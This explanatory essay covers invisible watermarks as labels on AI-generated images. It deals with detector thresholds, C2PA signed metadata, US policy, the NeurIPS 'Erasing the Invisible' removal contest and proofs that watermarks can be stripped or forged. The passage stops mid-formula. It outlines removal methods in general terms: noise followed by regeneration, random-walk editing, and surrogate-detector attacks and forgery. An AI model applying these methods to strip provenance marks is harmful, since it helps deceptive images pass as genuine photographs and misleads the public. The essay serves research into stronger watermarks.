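# What the "Erasing the Invisible" competition implied for watermarks as labels on AI-generated images

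## How invisible watermarks label AI images, and why governments turned to them

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image's content that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. Companies that run AI image generators use these watermarks to label the output, so that someone who finds an image later can learn that AI made it. A visible logo could also label the image, but it spoils the picture and anyone can crop it out. By the end of 2023, the US government and the leading AI companies had settled on invisible watermarks, together with signed records attached to the file, as a main way of labelling AI images. A year later, 298 teams tried to strip such watermarks from images in a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which the organisers describe in *A technical report on "erasing the invisible"*. What their success means depends on how the watermarks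 work and what governments expected of them.

Labelling has three stages, usually carried out by different parties. The generator adds the watermark when it makes the image. Later, a detector, the program that decides whether an image carries a given watermark, examines a copy that may have been shrunk, cropped or recompressed. A platform then uses the result to label the image, or a fact-checker weighs it with other evidence.

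*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency NIST, points out that most marking happens in software around the model, so anyone with the source code can switch it off before generating an image. It also notes that each developer's mark tends to need its own detector. A positive result therefore points to one particular generator. A fact-checker learns much less from a negative result, since the picture could be a photograph, the output of a generator that adds no mark, or a marked image that has lost its mark.

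### Two ways to hide a mark

One way to watermark an image is to change its pixels slightly after it is made. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) describes a system of this kind, designed to hide web links in printed photographs, like invisible QR codes, rather than to label AI images. A neural network called the encoder takes a picture and a message of 100 bits (ones and zeros) and computes a faint overlay, which the system adds to the picture. A second network, the decoder, recovers the bits from a copy. The team trained the two networks together and, between encoding and decoding, damaged the images at random with tilt, blur, colour shifts, noise and JPEG compression. This training favours messages that survive such damage.

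To test it, they showed marked images on six printers and screens and photographed the results with three cameras. Across 1,890 photographs, the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits on average. With the worst printer, it recovered 88% or less from about one photograph in twenty. This is good evidence that the mark survives incidental damage, but not that it survives attack, because nobody in the test was trying to remove it.

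The other approach adds the mark while the image is being generated, rather than altering a finished image. A diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, starts from an array of random noise and refines it step by step into a picture. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) put the mark into that starting noise and let the model run as usual. They take the noise's Fourier transform, which describes an array as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and set its low-frequency values to a fixed pattern of concentric rings, which serves as the key. They use rings because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after rotation. The mark slightly changes how the scene is laid out, and there is no unmarked original for comparison.

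To find the mark, the owner runs the model backwards, from the picture to an estimate of the noise it started from. This works well enough even without the user's prompt. The owner then measures the average distance between the key and what sits in its place:

$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left|k_i^*-\mathcal{F}(x_T')_i\right|$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions that hold the key, $k^*$ is the key and $\mathcal{F}(x_T')$ is the Fourier transform of the recovered noise. A small distance means the mark is probably present. Only someone with access to the model can do the calculation, so an outside fact-checker depends on the owner's cooperation. NIST adds that marks of this type can hold little data, whereas StegaStamp's 100 bits are enough for a serial number. Wen and colleagues assumed a fairly weak attacker who tries common edits such as blurring, cropping and rotation.

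### Where the detector draws the line

Each detector produces a number, and the operator has to choose the threshold at which that number counts as a detection.

Take a 100-bit message. The detector extracts 100 bits from an image and counts how many agree with the message that the generator embeds. An ordinary photograph contains no message, so each bit agrees by luck about half the time and the count lands near 50. Suppose the operator asks for at least 66 matches. An unmarked photograph reaches that with the same probability as 66 or more heads in 100 coin tosses:

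$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{1}{2^{100}}\sum_{i=66}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\approx 0.0009$$

The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked images that the detector wrongly flags. At a threshold of 66 matches it is about 0.09%, or 900 photographs in a million. At a threshold of 60 it would be 2.8%, or about 28,000 in a million. The true positive rate is the share of watermarked images that the detector flags. If 950 out of 1,000 marked images still show at least 66 matches after people have cropped and compressed them, the rate is 95%. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer genuine photographs but misses more marked images.

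The threshold also determines what counts as removing a watermark. An attacker has to change the image enough that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping it looking the same or nearly so. If the threshold is 66 matching bits out of 100, flipping 35 bits is enough, even though the 65 that still match could suggest a watermark.

The coin-toss formula assumes that the extracted bits are independent, which isn't quite true. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for invisible watermarks, checks how much this matters. At false positive rates of 1% or below, the formula gave nearly the same true positive rates as a comparison with real unmarked images, so the simplification looks harmless there. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first and then measure how many marked images the detector still catches. *WAVES* (2024), an earlier benchmark, fixes the rate at 0.1% because false alarms are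 harmful. For example, a news agency's genuine war photograph could be labeled "made with AI". Tree-Ring's owner can likewise set the threshold so that an unmarked image would rarely match the key closely enough to be flagged.

### Signed metadata and how it disappears

Provenance metadata is a record of an image's origin and edits. It is attached to the file, outside the picture. The industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see it under the name Content Credentials. A C2PA white paper (2025) divides the record into assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the file, for instance that some tool created or edited it, and they can name an AI system as the source. The claim ties these statements to a signer. The camera or software signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the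 matching public key.

Every record must also include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change at all. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since signing, and a matching hash shows that the record belongs to this exact file. Chance matches are so unlikely that the check needs no threshold, unlike a watermark detector. Verification software also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list, because anyone can make their own certificate.

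NIST likens the signature to notarisation, because it shows that the signer vouched for the statements in the record, but the signer may be wrong. For example, a camera might sign a picture that its own built-in AI has already retouched.

The bigger practical problem is that the record is easily lost. Social media platforms routinely resize and recompress uploads, which changes the file so that it no longer matches the hash. Many also strip metadata on purpose, often for privacy, since it can reveal where and when someone took a picture. A screenshot creates a new file that never had a record. None of this requires skill or bad intent. C2PA acknowledges in its own explainer that people can remove the metadata.

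A watermark sits in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot, but it holds little information and its detector sometimes makes mistakes. The signed record can hold a full history and is very hard to fake, but it only helps while it stays attached to the image. Companies therefore often combine the two. The watermark carries an identifier for a copy of the signed record stored online, so a checking program can retrieve that copy if the attached record is gone.

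In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (identifiers computed from how a picture looks, with nothing hidden in it). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, and those required either an intact C2PA record or a watermark that leads to one. On that analysis, the confidence comes from the signature, which the watermark helps to find again if it is lost.

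### What Washington asked for

US officials took up labelling in 2023, as image and voice generators improved and the 2024 presidential election approached. SecurityWeek reported growing worry about fraud and misinformation. That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

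Under the fifth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised mechanisms that let users understand whether content comes from AI, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content". They also promised tools for checking whether a company's own system had made a given item. The mark had to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user.

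The commitment was loose. Because of the words "or both", a company could keep its promise with metadata alone, which a screenshot does not preserve. The text neither defines "robust" nor sets a test for it, so it is unclear whether a mark has to withstand compression or deliberate attempts to remove it. The commitment did not cover text. It also excluded image generators already on the market, because it applied only to models more powerful overall than the existing ones (for images, the document names DALL-E 2). The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not say who would hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined in September, when the administration called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary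 Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

On October 30, 2023, the White House issued *Executive Order 14110*, which aimed in part to help Americans tell "when content is generated using AI and when it is not". The order defined watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI". The NeurIPS competition later tested how difficult watermarks were to remove.

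Section 4.5 of the order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on the existing standards, tools and methods for tracking where content comes from, labelling synthetic content ("such as using watermarking") and detecting it. The department then had 180 days to develop guidance on these tools, and the White House budget office had another 180 days after that to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their official content. The section did not require private companies to mark anything.

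The resulting report was NIST's survey, published in November 2024, a month before the NeurIPS conference. NIST distinguished two properties that the voluntary commitments had conflated. A *robust* watermark survives changes not meant to remove it, such as compression or cropping, while a *secure* one withstands deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. Forgery means making the detector flag an image that the watermark's owner never marked. NIST wrote that most current schemes "have been consistently found vulnerable to removal", including Tree-Ring under some conditions. Researchers had also forged a wide variety of image watermarks, which lowered detector performance by around 5 to 20%, depending on the method. NIST left open how far the effort and computing power needed for removal would deter real offenders.

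NIST, the government's technical agency, suggested giving an image both a robust watermark, which platforms are unlikely to strip, and signed metadata for those who receive the file intact. But it regarded no single technique as a comprehensive solution, and it had documented that watermarks were vulnerable to attack before the competition's results were widely known.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but in September of that year C2PA still listed the NIST report among the independent reviews of its standard. The revocation removed the instruction to carry out the order's later steps, including the budget office's labelling guidance, which would not have been due until about June 2025. The voluntary commitments did not depend on the order, and the companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In Congress,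 a 2025 bill would direct NIST's parent department to help develop voluntary standards for watermarking and provenance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*. The European Union set binding rules on marking AI output in Article 50 of its AI Act, while Google and others continued to use their own watermarks, such as SynthID.

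## What the competition tested and found

The contest grew out of *WAVES*, the benchmark that fixes the false positive rate at 0.1%. Before it, researchers had tested each new watermark with their own attacks and measures of image quality, which made the results hard to compare. *WAVES* tested three watermarks against the same 26 attacks, which ranged from ordinary damage, such as cropping and compression, to having an AI model redraw the picture. The watermarks were StegaStamp, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, which retrains the last stage of a generator so that every picture comes out marked. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes *WAVES* as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind and credits it with exposing new weaknesses in all three watermarks.

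The watermarks failed against different attacks. Redrawing the image destroyed Stable Signature's mark but did little harm to StegaStamp's. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell almost to zero when the attacker had access to part of the generator. A watermark that withstands all 26 attacks on a fixed list may still fail against a new one designed for it, and a contest with prizes is a reasonable way to look for such attacks.

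Researchers at the University of Maryland led the organising team, with colleagues at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and other US universities. The four lead student organisers and two of the professors, Furong Huang and Tom Goldstein, had all worked on WAVES. One of the organisers, Yuxin Wen, was the lead author of Tree-Ring, a variant of which was among the targets, and the group was not hostile to watermarks. According to *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*, an account from TRAILS, a research institute at the university, the watermarking startup Trufo helped fund $7,000 in prizes.

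### What the attackers knew

Entrants received a folder of watermarked images and sent back altered copies. In the black-box track, they knew nothing about the watermark. Companies commonly keep their watermarking methods confidential, according to the contest's website, Erasing the Invisible, and this track simulated an attack under those conditions. In the beige-box track, each image was labeled with its watermarking method, but entrants still did not know the method's secret settings or which generator had made the image.

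In *Erasing the Invisible*, an early announcement of the competition, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues promised 10,000 images to work on and a final evaluation on 50,000. The actual contest used 300 images per track, according to the winning team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, team members Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) add that half of the images in the beige-box track carried a modified StegaStamp watermark and half carried a variant of Tree-Ring.

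The black-box track had a wider variety of watermarks. TRAILS counts eight watermarking pipelines in the competition, ranging from older, basic ones to the state of the art, and says some of the black-box watermarks were complex combinations. It does not name the eight or say whether any company was using one in a product. The results are therefore good evidence about published academic methods but weaker evidence about any particular commercial watermark.

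Teams could submit up to five times a day from September 16 to November 7, 2024, and see their scores. A team could have made about 265 scored attempts, though the average was about nine. Even in the black-box track, a team that knew nothing about the watermark could learn from the leaderboard whether its latest attack had worked. Someone attacking a real watermark gets similar feedback only if the company offers a public detector.

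### How the organisers kept score

Each submission received two scores. The first was the share of images in which the detector still found the watermark. To set the threshold for detection, the organisers ran the detector on 10,000 unwatermarked images and measured how far each decoded message was from the true one. They chose a distance that would wrongly flag about 0.1% of those images, or roughly 10. An attacked image counted as still watermarked if its decoded message was closer to the true one than that distance.

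Researchers often report a single number that averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold. *WAVES* rejects this measure because a detector can do well on average and still miss many marked images at the strict thresholds a platform would need.

The second score measured the loss of image quality. Without it, a team could win by returning 300 plain grey images. No single formula captures what people notice in a picture, so the organisers combined eight. Some compare each attacked image with the original pixel by pixel, and one uses a neural network to estimate how different the two would look to a person. Others compare the whole set of attacked images with the originals, or estimate whether a picture has become uglier or gained visible flaws.

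These measures have different units, so the organisers had to put them on a common scale. WAVES set the scale for each measure using a large pool of attacked images, with 0.1 at the 10th percentile of damage and 0.9 at the 90th. If the contest kept that scale, a quality loss of 0.14 means the images came out nearly as well as the least damaged tenth in WAVES. It does not mean that they lost 14% of their quality or that nobody could see the change.

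The published totals fit a simple rule, with $D$ for the share still detected and $Q$ for the quality loss:

$$\text{total}=\sqrt{D^2+Q^2}$$

The score is the distance from a perfect attack, for which $Q$ and $D$ would both be zero. Returning the images untouched would score badly because $Q$ would be zero but $D$ would be close to 1.

A team could have gamed the automatic scoring with images that scored well but looked wrong to a person, so the organisers had human judges check the final ranking. The rules on the contest's website, Erasing the Invisible (2024), also required leading teams to hand over their methods and code to qualify for a prize.

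### Nearly all the marks came off

The contest drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The organisers report in *A technical report on "erasing the invisible"* that the top five teams, on average, removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while keeping high visual quality. The leaders did better, and the table gives the top three in each track, as listed by Shamshad and colleagues. The image counts are calculated from the percentages.

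| Track | Team | Still detected | Images out of 300 | Quality loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | MBZUAI | 4.3% | 13 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | Sharif | 6.3% | 19 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | UFL | 8.7% | 26 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | MBZUAI | 3.7% | 11 | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | Sony | 5.0% | 15 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | Sharif | 12.7% | 38 | 0.222 | 0.256 |

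(TRAILS gives third place in the black-box track to the Sony team instead. Perhaps the judges or the code check changed the order.)

With so few images, the decimals mean little. If someone ran the same attack on a new batch of similar images, the share still detected could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7%, which is still far too low for a watermark to work as a label.

Removal worked mainly because the best teams adapted their attacks to each image's watermark. Even in the black-box track, many watermarks left recognisable traces that teams could use to sort the images.

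Keeping the method secret seems to have protected the watermarks very little. The winner left 13 watermarks readable when not told the method and 11 when told it. The comparison is rough because the two tracks used different sets of watermarks and every team could see its scores. Still, nothing in these results should reassure a company that relies mainly on secrecy.

In WAVES, StegaStamp stood up well to attacks that ruined the other watermarks. In the competition, however, the winners achieved their best balance between removal and image quality on the StegaStamp images. The competition used a modified version of StegaStamp, so the two tests are not identical, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that WAVES used general-purpose attacks while the contestants could build one for the target. A good result against a standard list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a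 watermark is secure.

The winning team could remove more watermarks than its final results show. An earlier version of its beige-box entry left only 2.3% of the marks readable, but with a quality loss of 0.192. The team let a few more marks survive in return for better-looking pictures, because that improved its total score. By then, almost all of the remaining penalty came from quality loss. In the black-box track, erasing the last 13 marks with no further quality loss would have lowered the winner's total only from 0.143 to 0.136.

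Shamshad and colleagues call the damage to the images negligible. Their pixel measurements for the StegaStamp images imply a typical error of about 10 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. That is a real change, but someone scrolling past without the original for comparison would probably not notice it. The damage was greatest in the roughly one-third of black-box track images where the team could find no trace of a watermark. These needed heavier treatment and lost some fine detail. A watermark that leaves no recognisable trace may therefore be worth having even if it can be removed, because removing it does more damage to the image.

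Newer methods may remove watermarks with less damage to the image. MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026) describes one, developed at MBZUAI and Michigan State University, whose output looks indistinguishable from the original in an example where five other methods leave obvious damage.

### What removal does to a label

A removal rate measures how often an attack succeeds. A platform that labels images is also concerned with how many AI images go unlabeled and how often its labels are correct.

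Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 carry a watermark, using a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 unmarked images. If every mark is intact and readable, it also flags all 10,000 marked images, so about 91% of its 10,990 flags are correct.

Now suppose that people attack half of the marked images as successfully as the black-box winner did. The detector still finds the mark in 4.3% of those 5,000, or 215 images, and the other 4,785 go unlabelled. The number of false flags stays at 990, because nobody has touched the unmarked images. The share of flags that are right becomes

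$$\frac{5{,}000+215}{5{,}000+215+990}\approx 84\%$$

| Marked images attacked | Marked images flagged | Marked images missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 990 | 91% |
| Half | 5,215 | 4,785 | 990 | 84% |
| All | 430 | 9,570 | 990 | 30% |

In the middle case, the platform loses nearly half of its coverage, but a positive result remains almost as trustworthy as before because removal takes away true flags without adding false ones. If nearly everyone stripped the marks, as in the last row, most of the remaining flags would be mistakes.

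The 84% also depends on how common marked images are. If only 1,000 of the million carried a mark, about half of the flags would be wrong even if nobody tried to remove the marks. Running more detectors would also add false flags. With eight detectors, one per generator, each with a 0.1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the platform would wrongly flag about 7,900 images instead of 990. Stricter thresholds would reduce false flags but make the marks easier to remove.

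The 4,785 missed images would not be a random half, because most people who post an AI picture have no reason to strip its watermark. Those who do include people who want to pass the picture off as a photograph, and governments most wanted those pictures labelled. A platform could therefore label the great majority of its AI images correctly and still miss most of the deceptive ones.

### What the contest left out

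Nobody in the contest tried to forge a watermark. The calculation above assumes a fixed number of false flags, but forgery would add more, so it could damage trust in positive results in a way that removal does not. The contest's scores don't measure how easily the same watermarks could be forged.

Every image in the contest started with a watermark. Someone who wants an unlabelled picture can instead use a generator that doesn't add watermarks, which takes no skill and doesn't degrade the image. If most people who want to deceive others do that, making watermarks harder to remove would catch few of them.

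The contest could not measure how often people try to attack marked images. The middle row of the table assumes, for illustration, that they attack half of them. The real share could be far lower, and it probably differs a lot between holiday pictures and fake photographs of politicians. The scores of the best few among 298 teams are also closer to what a capable and motivated attacker can do than to what an ordinary user would manage. That gap may narrow, since the winners published their approach and repeating a method takes less skill than inventing it.

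*A technical report on "erasing the invisible"*, by the competition's organisers, describes "critical vulnerabilities in state-of-the-art watermarking methods" but still calls invisible watermarks a promising way to identify AI images. The organisers released the images, scoring tools and results to help others build more robust watermarks and test them against the strongest known attacks. Shamshad and colleagues are blunter and call for a rethinking of watermark robustness, but they too want better watermarks.

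This response is sensible if better engineering can fix the flaws the contest exposed, but less so if every invisible watermark shares them, as some theoretical work suggests.

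## The case that a determined attacker can always remove the watermark

The theoretical case dates from 2023, when several researchers argued mathematically that better engineering cannot fully prevent watermark removal. One argument is that an invisible mark must be faint, so random noise can obscure it. Another applies to both faint and strong marks but assumes more about what the attacker can do.

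### Noise drowns a faint mark

Suppose someone adds random noise to a watermarked image and then has an AI model clean it up. The model fills in what pictures usually contain, and a faint pattern known only to the watermark's owner is not part of that. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do after this treatment:

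$$e_0(\mathcal{F}^t,D)+e_1(\mathcal{R}^t,D)\;\ge\;1-\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;W(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{F})}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of unmarked images, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of marked ones, and the superscript $t$ means "after treatment with noise level $t$". The detector $D$ misses a share $e_0$ of the treated marked images and wrongly flags a share $e_1$ of the treated unmarked ones. $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the picture is left under the noise, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance you would have to shift the unmarked images to turn them into the marked ones, using the pairing that makes that average smallest. The error function, erf, comes from the bell curve and rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0.

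A marked image differs only slightly from its unmarked original, but a detector with the key can tell them apart. Adding random noise to either image can produce many different noisy versions. When the noise is large compared with the difference between the two images, their sets of noisy versions overlap, and an image in the overlap could have come from either the marked or the unmarked one. Cleaning the image afterward doesn't help the detector, because the cleaning model has only the noisy version to work from and cannot restore what the noise destroyed.

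Suppose a detector's readings on unmarked images and on marked images each follow a bell curve, with the two centres one standard deviation apart. The detector flags every image whose reading is above some threshold.

| Threshold chosen so that | False flags | Missed marks | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two errors are equal | 31% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 5% of unmarked images are flagged | 5% | 74% | 0.79 |
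| 1% of unmarked images are flagged | 1% | 91% | 0.92 |
| 0.1% of unmarked images are flagged | 0.1% | 98% | 0.98 |

No threshold brings the sum below about 0.62, matching the formula. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the level used in the contest, the detector would catch fewer than 2 in 100 marked images.

The false flags in the theorem come from unmarked images that have had the same treatment as the marked ones. In practice, attackers treat only their own images, so a platform's errors would mostly be missed marks. Saberi and colleagues observed this in their tests, where the treatment lowered the detectors' confidence in marked images but did not consistently raise it for unmarked ones.

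Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023). Their attack adds noise to a watermarked image and then restores it with a cleaning model. They proved that it can defeat every possible detector for any watermark that shifts an image by no more than a fixed distance. They also proved that if a cleaning model can restore a noisy copy of the unmarked original, it can restore a noisy copy of the marked version almost as reliably, with a result close to the original. In tests on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images, this kind of attack removed over 99% of the marks for three of the four watermarks. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, took so much noise that image quality dropped.

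These experiments defeated detectors more thoroughly than the proofs guarantee. Saberi and colleagues treated 100 photographs carrying four subtle watermarks and found that all four detectors did little better than guessing. The faintest watermark shifted an image by about 4.2 units on average, apparently on a scale where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. If that is close to the true distance between the two collections, putting the bell curves one standard deviation apart would take noise about four times as large as the whole range from black to white, which would destroy any picture. Saberi and colleagues regard their limit as substantial at realistic distances, but it seems to need very heavy noise. The detectors failed at much lower noise, presumably because they are much worse than the ideal detector that the theorem has to cover. A faint watermark with a much better detector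 could therefore do better than these four without contradicting the theorem.

The competition supports the practical side of this argument. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a study of conflicts between watermarks and signed metadata, describes the winning entry as regenerating the image with a generative model, which is the same family of attack. The winners also removed StegaStamp's mark with less loss of image quality than Zhao and colleagues' results suggested.

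### Stronger marks, and forged ones

Zhao and colleagues saw that a defender might get around the theorem with a watermark that changes the image a lot. Such a watermark can still be impossible to notice if, as with Tree-Ring, there is no unmarked original to compare the image with. Saberi and colleagues measured a shift of about 118 units for Tree-Ring, against 17 for StegaStamp and 4 to 7 for the four subtle marks. At such distances, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If the two bell curves were six standard deviations apart, for example, it would guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at least 0.003. Tree-Ring did resist the noise treatment well.

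Saberi and colleagues also trained a stand-in detector on thousands of marked and unmarked images, looked for small changes that fooled it, and found that the same changes usually fooled the real detector. Against Tree-Ring, changes too slight to notice made the detector perform worse than chance, with marked images tending to score below unmarked ones. Part of this effect came from altering the unmarked images in the opposite direction. Fooling the StegaStamp detector took larger changes that might be visible. No theorem guarantees that this attack will work, and it requires many images that carry the same watermark, although an attacker could gather those from the internet without using the real detector. The contest supports the general finding, since entrants also removed variants of both Tree-Ring and StegaStamp.

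The same team also forged watermarks. With only ordinary access to a watermarking system, they transferred its watermark to photographs it had not produced. Every detector they tested became less reliable. They worry that someone could use this technique to make an obscene picture look like a particular company's output.

Robustness leaves room for forgery. A robust detector has to flag a marked image after moderate editing, and some moderate edits change what the picture means. If someone paints a gun into a bystander's hand in a marked street scene, the mark may well survive, and the detector will then attribute the altered scene to the company. A stricter detector would flag fewer such images but would also be easier to evade. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes a guarantee against both forgery and evasion. If an attacker changes an image by less than a fixed distance,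 the number of matching bits can neither fall far enough to hide a mark nor rise far enough to fake one. The guarantee covers only small changes to the pixels, and painting in a gun is a much larger change.

### When any equally good picture will do

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) make the most general argument, that *strong* watermarks cannot exist. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as cropping or edits below a certain size.

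Their starting point is that an attacker may not need to keep the same picture. If the prompt was "a long and winding beach", any other beach picture of the same quality will do. They then make two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a candidate picture is at least as good an answer to the prompt as the one they started with.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Enough of these changes in a row must also be able to lead from any good picture to any other, without taking impossibly long.

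The attacker makes a small random change to the picture, keeps the change if the picture is still good enough, discards it if not, and repeats. This process is called a random walk. After enough steps, where the walk ends up hardly depends on where it began, just as you can't work out a deck's original order once it has been shuffled well. The final picture is then effectively a random draw from all the good pictures, uninfluenced by the watermark's secret key.

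At this point, the detector's own accuracy works against it. A detector with a low false positive rate must, by definition, rarely flag a picture that someone chose without using the key. So the walk ends on an unflagged picture with probability at least about

$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}})$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the false positive rate and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the end of the walk still depends on its start. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 1% of dependence left, the attack succeeds about 98.9% of the time. (The simplest version of the theorem promises only about half of that, because it requires the walk to work only among pictures of at least median quality.) If the walk needs 1,000 steps and half of the random changes preserve quality, the attacker has to try about 2,000 changes.

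The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark is in use, and can remove it with a weaker AI model than the one that made the picture. Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with only slight losses of quality as rated by GPT-4.

The competition cannot test this theorem because its scoring compared each altered image with the one the team had received. A team that returned a picture of a different beach would have scored badly, however good the picture was. Zhang and colleagues' definition of success may be more relevant to labelling, though, because someone who wants a fake photograph of a flood can usually use any convincing one.

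### Whether the assumptions hold for images

The main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), tested both assumptions by running random walks on texts carrying three different watermarks. The walks mixed slowly. Even after hundreds of edits, AI models correctly picked which of two texts the walk had started from in all 4,555 tests. The best automated judge of quality was right only about 77% of the time. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, which fell to about 10% after human reviewers rejected the results that had got worse.

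These results make the theorem a much less reliable guide to practice, but they do less to show that attacks will fail. About a quarter of the texts lost their watermark, even though every text could still be traced to its origin. An attacker only has to move a text outside the region that the detector recognises, which can happen long before the walk becomes independent of its starting point. Slow mixing therefore removes the guarantee of success but doesn't make failure likely. The reviewers were also ten volunteers, and the best judge was a version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues expected attackers to gain more than defenders as models improve, because better models are also better judges.

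The assumption about quality holds better for some media than for others. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that it fails for computer programs, because no general procedure can check whether a program does what the prompt asked for. Pictures seem easier, because a person can see at a glance whether a beach still looks like a beach, and an attacker who wants to remove the watermark from only one picture can check the result by eye. Small changes are also easy to make, because a generator can repaint one patch at a time. Zhang and colleagues did this in their image tests, but they used a model not much weaker than the one that had made the pictures, and they call those results preliminary.

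It is less clear that small steps can connect all the good pictures. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits, where every draft along the way has to be a good story. Good texts may fall into separate groups that such edits can't connect, and the same could be true of pictures. The proof would then fail, although an attacker could still succeed if the group they start in contains unflagged pictures.

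Some attacks take much longer than others. Zhang and colleagues call theirs "not very efficient". In Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, one method of rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take about six hours for a single text. Adding noise to an image and cleaning it up takes one pass, and the main drawback is lost image quality. The theorem matters most when the watermarked generator is much better than any the attacker can run, because otherwise the attacker could use an unmarked one.

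### Watermarks with proven guarantees

Cryptographers have been building watermarks with proofs of robustness. Many of these use pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so a reader can recover it even after some of the bits have flipped. A pseudorandom code does this too, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. The proof that it looks random assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, an unproven but widely used kind of assumption. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) identifies the problem as learning parity with noise.

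Gunn, Zhao and Song applied the idea to pictures in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024). Like Tree-Ring, their watermark sits in the starting noise. The code sets the sign of each number in that noise, and its size is random. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell this noise from the ordinary kind, so picture quality doesn't suffer. The detector runs the model backwards, reads off the signs and decodes them. It finds the mark if fewer than a set number of signs have flipped.

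*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that no such watermark stays reliable once an attacker can change more than half of the bits, and that schemes exist that withstand changes to any smaller share. The reason resembles the argument about noise. Replacing every bit with a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves a purely random string, so a detector that still flagged the result would also have to flag random content.

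These proofs do not contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because they limit the attacker differently. The proofs of robustness limit how far the attacker may move the image, or the noise behind it, while the theorem restricts only the quality of the result. Two pictures of the same beach can be equally good and differ in nearly every pixel, so an attacker can preserve quality while going far beyond any limit on distance. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the provably robust watermarks are "weak", and the researchers themselves say that resisting removal may be possible when the attacker can make only limited changes.

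By Saberi and colleagues' quality figures, even the noise treatment that defeated the faintest watermark changed each image about five times as much as the watermark had. A proof that covers only changes about as small as the watermark's would not have applied to that treatment.

The newest of these schemes has a more ambitious guarantee. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, consider an attacker who can change the starting noise by at most a distance $\epsilon$ and who may first send the detector a large batch of test images. They prove that

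$$\Pr[\text{attacker removes mark with budget }\epsilon]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{random noise of size }\sqrt2\,\epsilon\text{ removes it}]+\text{negligible}$$

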